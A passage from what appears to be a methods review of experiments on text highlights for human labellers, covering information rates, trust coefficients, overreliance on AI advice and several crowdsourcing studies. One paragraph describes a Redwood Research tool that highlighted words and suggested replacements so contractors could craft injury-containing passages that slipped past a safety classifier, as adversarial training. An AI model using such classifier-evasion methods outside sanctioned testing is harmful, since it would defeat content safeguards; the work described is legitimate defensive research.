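$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Unaided accuracy of 78.01% gives 0.240 bits per label, and 84.52% with covariance highlights gives 0.378 bits, which is 1.58 times as much. Decision time fell by a factor of 1.34. Multiplying the two gives 2.11, very close to the published increase of 113%, from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second. (The small difference arises because workers were better at positive reviews than at negative ones.)

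The same workers went from about 404 labels per hour to 541, a rise of a third. Correct labels per hour rose by 45%, from about 315 to 457. Someone who pays for labels will understand these figures more easily than bits. On the book task, the information rate rose by only 19%.

The doubling does matter to a buyer who collects several labels per text and takes a majority vote. If workers made their mistakes independently, five unaided workers would get 92.6% of reviews right using 45 seconds of labour per review, and three workers with covariance highlights would get 93.6% right using 20 seconds. But the mistakes probably aren't independent with highlights, because all three workers see the same highlighted words and are likely to make the same mistake when those words suggest the wrong label.

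A combined score also builds in a trade-off between speed and accuracy that may not suit the project. Suppose highlights cut decision time from 10 seconds to 5 and accuracy from 90% to 80%. Workers then make twice as many mistakes, yet the information rate rises from 0.053 to 0.056 bits per second. That trade might be fine for sorting film reviews but would be unacceptable for screening medical notes. The rate is also the same for a worker who is right 78% of the time and an equally fast one who is wrong 78% of the time, because reversed labels carry just as much information. It can reasonably supplement a table of accuracy and time but is a poor substitute for it.

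### Agreement and overreliance

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both overall agreement and the switch fraction to measure how far people follow a model. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changed to the model's answer, out of those where the two initially disagreed. To calculate it, a tester needs a first decision made without the model. Neither measure depends on whether the answer was correct, so a tester should report both separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

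*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ways of presenting AI advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants in some conditions followed its advice more often and made more correct decisions, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Lower agreement with the AI is not reassuring either. *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, by Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt, summarises a follow-up study in which 200 people saw an AI's verdict on short texts, with or without highlights and a confidence score. With more explanation, they followed the AI less often and were wrong more often as a result. A tester who measured only agreement might have mistaken the drop for healthy scepticism.

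Overreliance has two common definitions, and they can give very different figures. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 reviews. Working alone, a labeller makes the same mistake on 8 of them and gets 12 right. After seeing the model's answers, the labeller keeps the 8 mistakes and switches to the wrong answer on 3 of the 12. The simpler definition is the share of the model's wrong answers that the labeller ends up giving, which is 11 of 20, or 55%. The stricter definition includes only the reviews the labeller first got right, and is the share of those switched to the model's wrong answer, which is 3 of 12, or 25%.

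Raees and Papangelis found each approach in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The stricter definition excludes the 8 shared mistakes because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. But this definition requires people to make a first decision before they see the AI's answer. In a study without that step, researchers can use the unaided group to estimate how many of the model's mistakes people would have made anyway.

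*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct, and people missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. These percentages refer to different sets of questions, so their ratio doesn't show how much more often one mistake happened than the other. Studies should report the raw counts along with the rates.

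### What a trust coefficient of 1.215 means

Schmidt and Biessmann defined their trust coefficient as the information rate against the model's predictions divided by the rate against the true labels:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{I(H;\text{model})/t}{I(H;\text{truth})/t}$$

They valued the measure partly because it includes decision time, but both rates use the same time, so the time cancels out. The measure therefore only compares how closely workers matched the model with how closely they matched the truth.

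| Highlights | Books | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.713 |
| LIME | 0.956 | 0.961 |
| Covariance | 0.959 | 1.215 |

They interpret values above 1 as overtrust and values below 1 as a sign that workers relied on their own judgement. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) presents a score of exactly 1 as perfect calibration. But 1 cannot be the right target, because with a model that is right 87% of the time, a labeller who made no mistakes would score 0.44, and one who copied every prediction would score 2.26.

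In the balanced two-label case, the value 1 has a different meaning. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *g*<sub>wrong</sub> the share of its mistakes that workers repeat, then

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)(2g_{\text{wrong}}-1)$$

The coefficient therefore exceeds 1 when workers repeat more than half of the model's mistakes. A value of 0.961 could mean that they repeated nearly half.

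The published rates allow a rough estimate of what happened on the reviews, assuming that the model was right on 87% of them:

| Highlights | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 34% |
| LIME | 86% | 48% |
| Covariance | 91% | 61% |

So the warning about covariance highlights was justified, and a milder one would have been right for LIME. Covariance highlights added about 10 points to overall accuracy on reviews the model had classified correctly and subtracted about 3.5 on the rest, for a net gain of 6.5. If workers had behaved the same way with a model that was right only 70% of the time, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

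Trust seems the wrong word for any of this, because the workers could not have trusted or distrusted a model they did not know existed. Miller similarly objects that the coefficient measures agreement, not a decision to rely on the model.

### Did the highlights reveal the label?

Label leakage would explain the pattern in the estimates. Schmidt and Biessmann hid the model's prediction but chose the highlights to support it. A worker who sees "worst", "waste" and "awful" highlighted can probably guess the prediction without reading the rest of the review. The model was right 87% of the time and unaided workers 78%, so workers who followed the hint would do better on average but would also repeat the model's mistakes. No group was more accurate than the model, and Bansal and colleagues include this experiment among those in which the AI alone would have done better than people with its help.

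But the highlights may also have helped workers read the text, since someone skimming could easily miss "worst". A group that saw the model's prediction without highlights would have shown whether the choice of highlighted words added anything beyond the prediction.

Schmidt and Biessmann tested random highlights in a separate run with books only. The information rate was 4.5% lower than with no highlights, so colour alone does not seem to have produced the gains. The test cannot show whether the real highlights helped by leaking the model's prediction or by pointing to good evidence, because random highlights do neither. The results are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. If the 4.5% drop refers to information about the model's predictions, and the baseline is the main experiment's 0.156 bits per second, then the trust coefficient of 0.673 for random highlights implies a rate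 of 0.221 against the true labels. That is higher than the 0.197 workers achieved with covariance highlights. Random colouring is unlikely to have beaten the real method, so the separate run probably differed in some other respect, such as its workers or its baseline. Randomly assigning workers to all four screens within one experiment would have avoided this problem.

### Stated trust

It is easy to ask people whether they trust a model, and questionnaires for measuring trust long predate language models, but the answers may have little to do with behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, while they expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. Convenience and the social burden of asking a person influenced which source they used, regardless of how good they thought it was.

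Trust ratings are harder to interpret when the question doesn't specify what is being trusted. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a type of model that first detects named concepts in its input and then predicts a label from them. The questionnaire did not separate trust in the detected concepts from trust in the label, so the researchers used participants' decisions instead. "I trust this system" has the same problem in a highlighting study, because people may find the highlighted words sensible but doubt the verdict. It would be better to ask about the words and the verdict separately.

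Ratings of usefulness need similar care. In the beer-review task run by Bansal and colleagues, 57% of participants found the AI's help useful when it showed only an answer and its confidence. With highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand, 70% did, but accuracy was not significantly higher. Such ratings still matter to anyone who wants staff to use a tool, and a tester can report them as preferences rather than as evidence of accuracy.

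Miller mainly objects that researchers treat any rise in trust as a success without knowing whether the trust is warranted. He proposes varying the model's quality. To test highlights this way, an experimenter could give one group a good classifier and another group the same classifier with random errors added to its answers, each with and without highlights. Good highlights should widen the difference in trust between the two classifiers. To measure reliance directly, the experimenter can then give participants new reviews and let them choose, before seeing the model's answer, whether to label each one themselves or leave it to the model. Participants would receive a bonus that depends on the result.

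## Testing highlights as a reading aid, with no model answer shown

When no model answer is on the screen, highlights work mainly by changing what people read. Fowler and Barker (1974) gave undergraduates magazine articles totalling about 8,000 words. Some students read clean copies, some highlighted their own, and others got copies with a fellow student's highlights. On a multiple-choice test a week later, the students with highlights did no better overall than those with clean copies. They did better on questions about the highlighted passages but slightly worse on questions about the rest.

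The highlights had apparently shifted the students' attention without adding to what they learned. On average, students remember and understand moderately more when an instructor picks the passages. However, Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez (2009) found that inappropriate highlights already on the page can impair comprehension. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak divided readers by cognitive style and found that irrelevant highlights significantly reduced comprehension in one group.

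Unlike students, labellers only need to answer one question about a text and can then forget it. They may therefore lose less by skipping the unmarked parts, as long as the answer isn't in them.

### Highlighted paragraphs in privacy policies

Wilson and colleagues (2016) tested highlights on a task of this kind. Crowd workers read a website's privacy policy and answered nine questions about it, such as whether the site collects health information. The policies averaged about 41 paragraphs. For each question, a simple classifier ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and workers saw the top five, the top ten or none of them highlighted. Ten workers read each of the 12 policies in each condition, for a total of 360 people.

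Workers with five highlighted paragraphs took a median of a little over 16 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for workers without highlights. Ten highlighted paragraphs saved almost no time. The differences were not statistically significant, though people often cite this experiment as evidence that highlights save time. Wilson and colleagues also collected the answers without highlights before the others, so they did not randomly assign workers between that condition and the other two.

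Accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups: 63 of 64, 64 of 66 and 61 of 63 answers matched those of skilled annotators. These figures come from the *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"* (2016), which corrects an error in how the original analysis calculated agreement. It also withdraws the claim that highlights made the task feel easier.

These figures are little help in judging how highlights affect individual workers. An answer counted only if at least 80% of the workers gave it, and questions with less agreement were excluded. If highlights misled one or two workers out of ten, the others outvoted them, and if they misled three, the question was excluded. About 97% of the remaining answers were correct, so highlights also had almost no room to improve accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a panel of ten can work with highlighted paragraphs,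 but someone who plans to use one labeller per text needs a different test.

### How a highlight saves time and causes misses

Wilson and colleagues asked the workers how they had used the highlights. Nearly half said they always read some of the unhighlighted text as well. Almost all the rest said they read it only when the highlighted paragraphs did not contain the answer. This second way of reading saves the most time, because workers skip the unhighlighted text when they don't need it.

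Suppose the highlighted passage takes *h* seconds to read, the rest takes *r* seconds, and the labeller stops after the highlight on a share *s* of the texts. Then

$$\text{mean time} = h + (1-s)\,r$$

In an invented example, the highlight takes 6 seconds to read and the rest of the text takes 18. A labeller who stops after the highlight on 60% of texts and reads the others in full averages 13.2 seconds per text, compared with 24 seconds for reading every text in full.

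If the highlight suggests the wrong answer in 10% of texts, and the labeller stops early just as often on those as on the rest, the labeller will decide 6 texts in every 100 on misleading evidence, without seeing the sentence that would have corrected it. A more careful labeller, who stops early on only 30% of texts, makes 3 such mistakes but needs 18.6 seconds per text. Stopping early more often saves more time but also causes more of these mistakes.

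For instance, a labeller might have to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a study of people aged 60 or over. A highlight on "loneliness is common among older adults" could lead them to answer yes, even though the participants, described three sentences later, were students aged 18 to 25.

Skimming also makes it harder for readers to notice a contradiction in the text they do look at. *Reading and skimming clinical information* (2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which medical students read accurate and inaccurate clinical statements. When reading for comprehension, they spent longer rereading the inaccurate ones. When skimming, they showed no significant difference in rereading. The texts had no highlights, so the result supports only one step of the argument, that people who skim check less of what they read against what they know.

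Highlights can also prevent misses, since unaided labellers skip text too and a highlight may lead them to a sentence they would have passed over. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while highlights correct some mistakes and cause others. To tell these effects apart, a tester can include texts whose deciding sentence is outside the highlight and report accuracy on those texts separately.

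### An experiment with good and bad highlights

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) varied the quality of the highlights. Each worker did one of three tasks. Two used abstracts of scientific papers, as in a systematic review, where researchers have to find every study relevant to a question. In one, workers decided whether a study involved adults aged 60 or over, and in the other, whether it involved technology for social interaction online. The third task was much easier: deciding whether an Amazon review was about a book.

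The highlights were human rationales. In an earlier round, crowd workers had classified the texts and marked the passages that supported their answers, which produced 2,722 highlights. Two of the researchers then graded each highlight:

- **Bad:** could lead a worker to the wrong decision.
- **Neutral:** gives no information for the decision.
- **Suboptimal:** could help, but the text has better evidence elsewhere.
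- **Good:** has enough information to support the right decision.

They counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful. Where a text had only useful or only useless highlights, they wrote the missing kind themselves.

In the first experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 decisions. A server randomly assigned each worker to one of six screens. Four screens had useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the texts, respectively. The fifth combined all the highlights earlier workers had made for a text. It coloured a word if at least a third of those workers had marked it, and used a stronger colour for words that more of them had marked. The sixth had no highlights. The instructions told workers that highlighting *might* make the task easier.

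The table gives median figures per worker for accuracy and median decision times per text.

| Task | Accuracy, no highlights | Accuracy, all highlights useful | Time, no highlights | Time, fastest group with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 67% | 78% | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (combined highlights) |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (no useful highlights) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (all useful) |

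Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no highlights on any task. This is more informative than an ordinary null result because the researchers graded the highlights with the right decision in mind. A real tool can't do that, so the group shown only useful highlights was close to a best case. Schmidt and Biessmann did find higher accuracy without showing the model's answer, but their highlights came from a classifier that was more accurate than the workers.

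Still, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. Workers on the two abstract tasks made only eight or nine decisions each on average, so the gap between 67% and 78% is about one more correct decision per worker. On the Amazon task, people were already right 94% of the time, so they had little room to improve.

The evidence that bad highlights reduce accuracy is clearer but comes mostly from one task. On Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were 33% useful were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights. The 66% group was also significantly less accurate than the 100% group. On the social technology task, workers with useless highlights (0%) were significantly less accurate than those with 100% useful ones, but not significantly less accurate than those with no highlights. No other differences on that task were significant,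 and none were on the older-adults task. Ramírez and colleagues describe the harm as consistent across all three datasets. The general trend supports that description, but their significance tests don't fully support it.

### Why useless highlights made people faster

When every highlight was useful, workers were significantly faster than without highlights on two of the three tasks, the Amazon reviews and the social technology abstracts, but not on the older-adults task. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that workers could already decide quickly on that task by scanning for phrases such as "older adults" or "aged 60 and older", which would leave highlights little time to save.

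Surprisingly, the group with no useful highlights was significantly faster than the group with 33% useful highlights. On the social technology task it was the fastest group, at 18.51 seconds compared with 32.52 without highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned that the highlights were useless and looked at other parts of the text instead. Workers in the 33% group could not ignore all the highlights because some were useful.

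This explanation accounts well for the difference between 0% and 33%, but it is less convincing for the large speed advantage over people with no highlights. A worker who ignores highlights should take about as long as someone who never had any, and skipping the marked passage would save only the time it takes to read that passage. Workers on this task also saw an average of about three pages, with three abstracts per page, so they had little time to learn which highlights to ignore.

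The quality of their decisions is also evidence against it. Ramírez and colleagues pooled the decisions in each group and calculated F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of abstracts marked relevant that really are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant abstracts that workers found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

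A perfect score is 1. On the social technology task, workers without highlights scored 0.717. The scores with highlights depended heavily on the grade of the highlight:

| Share of texts with useful highlights | Bad | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

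Workers in the 0% group scored 0.333 on texts with bad highlights. If they had been ignoring the highlights, they should have scored close to 0.717, unless those texts happened to be harder. A simpler explanation is that many of them read the highlighted passage, accepted it and moved on, which would make them fast but often wrong. They may have learned a little, since the 33% group did even worse on these texts. But the 66% group did better than both, although its workers had the most reason to trust the highlights. There may have been too few texts with bad highlights for a clear pattern.

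The table also shows that the two kinds of "useless" highlight had very different effects. Neutral ones lowered scores by at most a few points, while bad ones lowered them drastically. Reporting only the share of useful highlights hides this difference. In the two mixed groups, scores with suboptimal highlights, which the researchers counted as useful, were also far below 0.717.

### Did good highlights improve decisions after all?

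The same F1 scores are some evidence that good highlights help. On texts with good highlights, F1 was above 0.717 in every group that had them. In the group with only useful highlights, F1 on texts with good ones was 0.845 for the older-adults task and 0.960 for Amazon reviews, compared with 0.830 and 0.937 for people without highlights. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the best highlights can improve classification.

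But the scores without highlights cover every text, while the scores with good highlights cover only the texts that had a good highlight. An abstract that states its purpose plainly is easier to classify and easier to highlight well, so part of the advantage could come from the abstracts themselves.

The combined highlights allow a fairer comparison because they covered all the texts. F1 scores were higher with them by 1.5 points on the older-adults task, 1.0 on social technology and 0.8 on Amazon reviews. These differences are small, and Ramírez and colleagues report no significance tests for them. They later ran another group without highlights on the same datasets, and its scores on the two abstract tasks differed from those of the first no-highlight group by 2.8 and 1.6 points, so a one-point difference between groups could easily be chance.

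Combining several people's highlights is still a sensible way to reduce the harm from bad ones. If five people mark a text and only one picks a misleading sentence, the combined version leaves that sentence unhighlighted. This works only if most of them choose well, as they did here.

Practice may also make highlights more useful. Workers who saw highlights made fewer mistakes as they progressed through the task, while those without highlights did not improve. Some of this improvement may be due to dropout, since workers who found the highlights confusing could quit early. Even so, a test with only a few texts may underestimate how much highlights would help staff who use them regularly.

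### Longer and more tiring tasks

Highlights might be more valuable when the work is demanding. In their second experiment, Ramírez and colleagues used only long abstracts from the social technology task and compared having no highlights with having highlights that were useful on 83% of texts. To make the work harder, they gave some workers six abstracts on each page instead of three, and others up to twelve pages instead of six. The 255 workers made 2,481 decisions.

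| Version | Time, no highlights | Time, highlights | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six abstracts per page | 23.43 s | 13.09 s | 44% |
| Twelve pages | 31.45 s | 20.65 s | 34% |

Median accuracy was 67% in all four groups, and the tests showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.68 and 0.65). Screening 1,000 abstracts at the median speeds for the longer pages would take about 6.5 hours without highlights and 3.6 hours with them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because 41% of the workers assigned to highlights on the longer pages took on the task, compared with 23% of those without.

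Even the workers without highlights were evidently skimming, as in Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment. A long abstract had more than 2,150 characters, or roughly 375 words, far too many to read properly in half a minute. Highlights let workers skim less text. In the first experiment, workers spent only one to five seconds more on long texts than on short ones, although the long texts were more than three times as long.

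The results don't include how many relevant studies people overlooked, which matters for a systematic review. Ramírez and colleagues note that expert screeners achieve over 96% accuracy, compared with 67% for a typical worker in this experiment. Highlights could save more time for reviewers who normally read every abstract carefully than they did for these workers, but they could also reduce accuracy more.

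### Highlights chosen by a model

The third experiment replaced the human rationales with machine-made highlights. BertSum and Refresh are programs that summarise a text by selecting sentences from it, and Ramírez and colleagues highlighted the top sentence each one selected. Neither program uses the question the worker has to answer. The third method, Bert-QA, was a version of BERT trained to find the answer to a question within a passage. It highlighted evidence for the worker's question, but the worker still made the decision.

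Most of the highlights on the abstracts were useless:

| Task | BertSum | Refresh | Bert-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 38% | 24% | 49% |
| Social technology | 43% | 18% | 40% |
| Amazon reviews | 56% | 62% | 59% |

Ramírez and colleagues had found the most consistent time savings when 66% to 100% of the highlights were useful, and none of the methods reached that range. Even when a paper had nothing to do with social technology, the subject of the question, Bert-QA still highlighted whatever came closest, which could make an irrelevant paper look relevant. Highlighting evidence that the paper was about something else, or highlighting nothing, would have been better.

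In the experiment, 1,035 workers made 8,129 decisions. One additional group saw the three methods' highlights combined, and another saw only the high-quality ones. None of the groups that saw highlights was significantly more accurate than the group without them. On Amazon reviews, only the hand-selected highlights saved time, and on the older-adults task none did.

On the social technology task, however, every kind of machine highlight made workers faster, even Refresh's, of which fewer than one in five were useful. Their decisions also got worse, with F1 scores between 0.677 and 0.684 for the three methods, compared with 0.733 without highlights. In the first experiment, too, nearly every highlighted group was faster on this task, regardless of how good the highlights were. A drop in decision time is therefore no evidence that a tool highlights the right passages. On a hard task, people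 may speed up because they treat any highlight as a reason to stop reading.

Removing the worst highlights helped, but not enough to give a clear benefit over showing none. With only high-quality highlights, the F1 score was 0.863 on the older-adults task, against 0.858 without highlights. It was 0.712 against 0.733 on social technology and 0.924 against 0.938 on Amazon reviews. Combining the three methods did little better, because a majority vote can't correct errors that most of the methods make.

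These programs date from 2018 and 2019. The models of 2026 would very probably choose better passages and recognise more often when a text has no evidence to mark, which should reduce the misses and might make the time savings safer. There is less reason to expect higher accuracy, since the highlights in the first experiment did not raise it significantly even though people had checked them by hand.

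Anyone testing a newer model can grade its highlights before recruiting participants. Two people can independently sort a sample into the four grades and compare results. In the 2019 study, the two coders agreed well, with chance-corrected scores between 0.66 and 0.87. If more than a third of the highlights are useless, or even a few percent are bad, it is probably better to improve the tool first or show highlights only where the model is confident.

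### Highlights for finding a classifier's failures

Word highlights may also help people find a classifier's mistakes faster. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Contractors had to write short story passages in which someone gets hurt but that a classifier would accept as injury-free. The tool used a gradient method to find the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and highlighted them in yellow. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool also listed replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

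Contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Against a classifier trained further on such failures, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The tool's list of replacements gave contractors text to use, while the highlights only marked places where a change might help. Redwood did not test the two features separately, so the highlights may have contributed a large part of the gain or almost none of it.

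## Testing highlights shown beside a model's answer

When people can see a model's answer, highlights should help them reject more of its mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. The hotel reviews were a poor test of this, because the model was far more accurate than the workers.

Other early experiments had the same weakness. Bansal and colleagues compared eight studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and in every one the model alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study, people sorting others into income categories were right 65% of the time on their own and 73% of the time with help from a model that was right 75% of the time.

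Two experiments avoided this weakness. In 2020, Carton and colleagues chose texts on which their model was often wrong. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues chose texts on which their model was about as accurate as people.

### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

Carton and colleagues had 480 crowd workers read 48 Wikipedia comments each and guess which of four ranges the toxicity ratings would fall in. Their neural network picked the right range for 86% of ordinary comments, most of which are harmless. For the experiment, they drew equally from the four ranges and included many of the model's mistakes, so the model was right on only 37.5% of the comments, judged by new ratings they collected. They warned workers that the model was "not entirely reliable" and paid 5 cents for each correct guess.

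One part of the network selected words from the comment, and the other predicted toxicity from those words alone. Training pushed the first part to select everything toxic, so that the model would rate the remaining text as harmless. Workers saw the selected words in red. Two groups saw simpler highlights, either the single most toxic passage or individual rude words that a linear classifier had learned to flag regardless of context.

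| What workers saw | Accuracy | Guess too low | Guess too high | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.544 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 s |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 s |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 s |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 s |
| Prediction and single passage | 0.526 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 s |
| Prediction and rude words | 0.518 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 s |

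Carton and colleagues call the two errors false negatives (missed toxicity) and false positives (false alarms). The three shares add up to 1 in every group, apart from rounding, so the error columns evidently count every guess that was too low or too high.

Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither accuracy (p = 0.96) nor agreement with the model, which stayed at 53%. It did cut the average time from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds (p = 0.032). But workers with no help took 10.16 seconds, so the highlights only made up for the time people had spent taking in the prediction. Workers who saw both the prediction and the highlights were barely faster or more accurate than those with no help.

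Showing workers the model's prediction raised their agreement with it from 43% to about 53%. This made them more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and highlights did not reduce that loss of accuracy.

The style of highlighting made no significant difference either, so a simple list of rude words did about as well as a neural network trained to explain its predictions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model predicted that about half of the comments were harmless, and all three styles left those comments mostly or entirely unmarked.

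The new ratings made the test harsher than its designers intended because they left the model much less accurate than unaided workers. There was plenty of bad advice to reject but little good advice to accept. The task may not have suited highlights either. Carton and colleagues suggest that the offensive words were easy to find, and that the hard part was predicting how other people would react to them. Predicting reactions is a different task from applying a written rule, as a moderator might do.

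### Why unmarked text can look safe

Highlights without a prediction changed which mistakes people made. The share of guesses that underestimated toxicity rose from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004), while the share that overestimated it fell from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). That would be worse for a platform concerned mainly with overlooked abuse. Accuracy alone would not have shown this change, because its overall drop was not significant (p = 0.29).

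The likely cause is that the model marked only evidence of toxicity. Harmless comments and toxic comments that the model missed both appear without red, so both look as though they have been checked and found clean. For example, a keyword highlighter would leave "Perhaps a picture book would suit you better than an encyclopedia" unmarked because it contains no rude word, and a worker looking for red would move on.

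In the groups that saw predictions, workers with highlights likewise agreed less often with predictions that a comment was toxic and more often with predictions that it was harmless. A red word gives people something specific to dispute ("that isn't an insult here"), which an unhighlighted comment does not. Carton and colleagues did not try marking evidence on both sides, but Bansal and colleagues did.

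### Reviews with the model's confidence as a baseline

Bansal and colleagues used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews. For each set, they trained a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and chose reviews so that it was right on 42 and wrong on 8, an accuracy of 84%. About 100 workers in each condition decided whether the reviews were positive or negative and learned after each one whether they had been right. The workers earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy and a larger one for exceeding 95%, so they could not earn either bonus by copying the model.

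One group worked alone. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often it was right. The remaining groups saw the same information with one of these kinds of highlights:

- **One class:** LIME marked the words that most supported the model's answer.
- **Two classes:** LIME also marked the words that supported the opposite answer, in a second colour.
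- **Adaptive:** the display showed one class when the model's confidence was above about 89% and both classes when it was lower.
- **Expert:** one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase for each class, and the display followed the adaptive rule.

On beer reviews, people scored 0.82 alone, the model scored 0.84, and people shown the model's answer and confidence scored 0.89. In the eight earlier studies, people with a model's help had never outscored both the model and people working alone. When one-class highlights were added, people scored 0.88, which was not significantly different from 0.89 (p = 0.24). Highlights did not significantly improve scores on book reviews either (p = 0.22). A third task, which used law school admission test questions and written explanations instead of highlights, gave the same result.

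The kind of highlight also made little difference. One-class and two-class highlights did not differ significantly on either set of reviews, and neither did adaptive highlights from LIME and from the expert. The comparison with the expert is important because it rules out the possibility that LIME simply picked poor words, in which case the expert's highlights should have worked better.

Confidence was a demanding baseline because it showed people where most of the model's mistakes were. Of the 8 mistakes, 7 fell among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. A worker who accepted the model's answers on the other 25 reviews would get 24 right. If that worker then judged the low-confidence reviews without the model, at the unaided average of 82%, they would get another 20.5 right. The total is 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, which matches the confidence group's score. The exact match is partly luck,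 because people are probably less accurate than their average on the reviews where the model has low confidence. Still, some workers did use roughly this method. Of the 90 who mentioned confidence when describing how they had worked, 27% said they distrusted the model when its confidence fell below a threshold.

### How gains and losses cancel

An unchanged average can hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews, one-class highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An invented labeller who judges 50 reviews, with the same 42 right and 8 wrong answers, shows how this can leave accuracy where it was:

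| | Answer and confidence | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 42) | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 8) | 4 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 50) | 44 | 44 |

Accuracy is 88% in both columns, but the labeller now repeats 6 of the model's 8 mistakes instead of 4. The model gives more than five right answers for every wrong one, so accepting right answers less than 5 points more often offsets accepting wrong ones 25 points more often.

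Whether highlights help overall depends on how often the model is right. If the same labeller behaved the same way with a model that was right 70% of the time, highlights would lower accuracy from 81.7% to 77.5%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would raise it from 93.0% to 96.3%. Three teams could therefore run the same test with different models and report that highlights harm accuracy, make no difference or improve it, even though people responded identically in all three tests. Reporting results separately for the model's right and wrong answers avoids this confusion and lets readers weigh the two kinds of mistake by how serious each is.

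Book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the model was wrong, one-class highlights improved accuracy by 5% over showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could get these reviews right without help, so they may have learned to be wary of the model after catching a few obvious mistakes. Among people whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% on beer reviews. This plausibly explains when highlights help, but the finding rests on eight reviews. A 5% improvement is therefore at most 0.4 of a review per person, and one or two unusual texts could produce it.

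Highlighting words for both classes was meant to keep people from blindly accepting the model's answer. In a pilot, it reduced the harm when the model was wrong, but it also somewhat reduced the benefit when the model was right. The adaptive version was meant to reduce the harm and keep the benefit. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Someone who doubts the model's answer still has to find the correct one.

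Many workers did not use the highlights to check the model. Among those who said they had used them, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews used them to read faster, and 17% used them to check the model's reasoning.

Later experiments support the broad result. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 experiment on tutoring decisions, found that wrong AI suggestions misled people. Highlighting within the text had no significant effect on this overreliance (p = 0.48), and written reasoning increased it (p = 0.004). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

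### Film genres: highlights that exposed mistakes

The best evidence in favour of highlights comes from *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021). In this study, 200 crowd workers read film plots that simple linear classifiers had assigned to two or three genres, and judged whether all the genres were correct. At least one genre was wrong for half of the films.

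Each worker judged 40 films, ten with each of four screens, in an order that varied between workers. One screen showed only the predicted genres. The others added a confidence bar for each genre, highlights, or both. To see highlights, workers clicked on a genre, which coloured the sentences that the classifier rated as evidence for that genre, with stronger colours for stronger evidence.

| Added to the predicted genres | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
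|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 81.0% | 66% |
| Confidence | 57.7% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Highlights | 60.4% | 80.0% | 59% |
| Confidence and highlights | 62.2% | 83.1% | 59% |

The last column can be calculated from the published rates because the model was wrong on half of the films, which makes overall agreement the average of the last two columns. Qu and colleagues write that people still accepted about 40% of false positives in the best case, but that figure matches the share of accepted predictions that were wrong. Even with the best screen, people accepted 59% of the wrong predictions.

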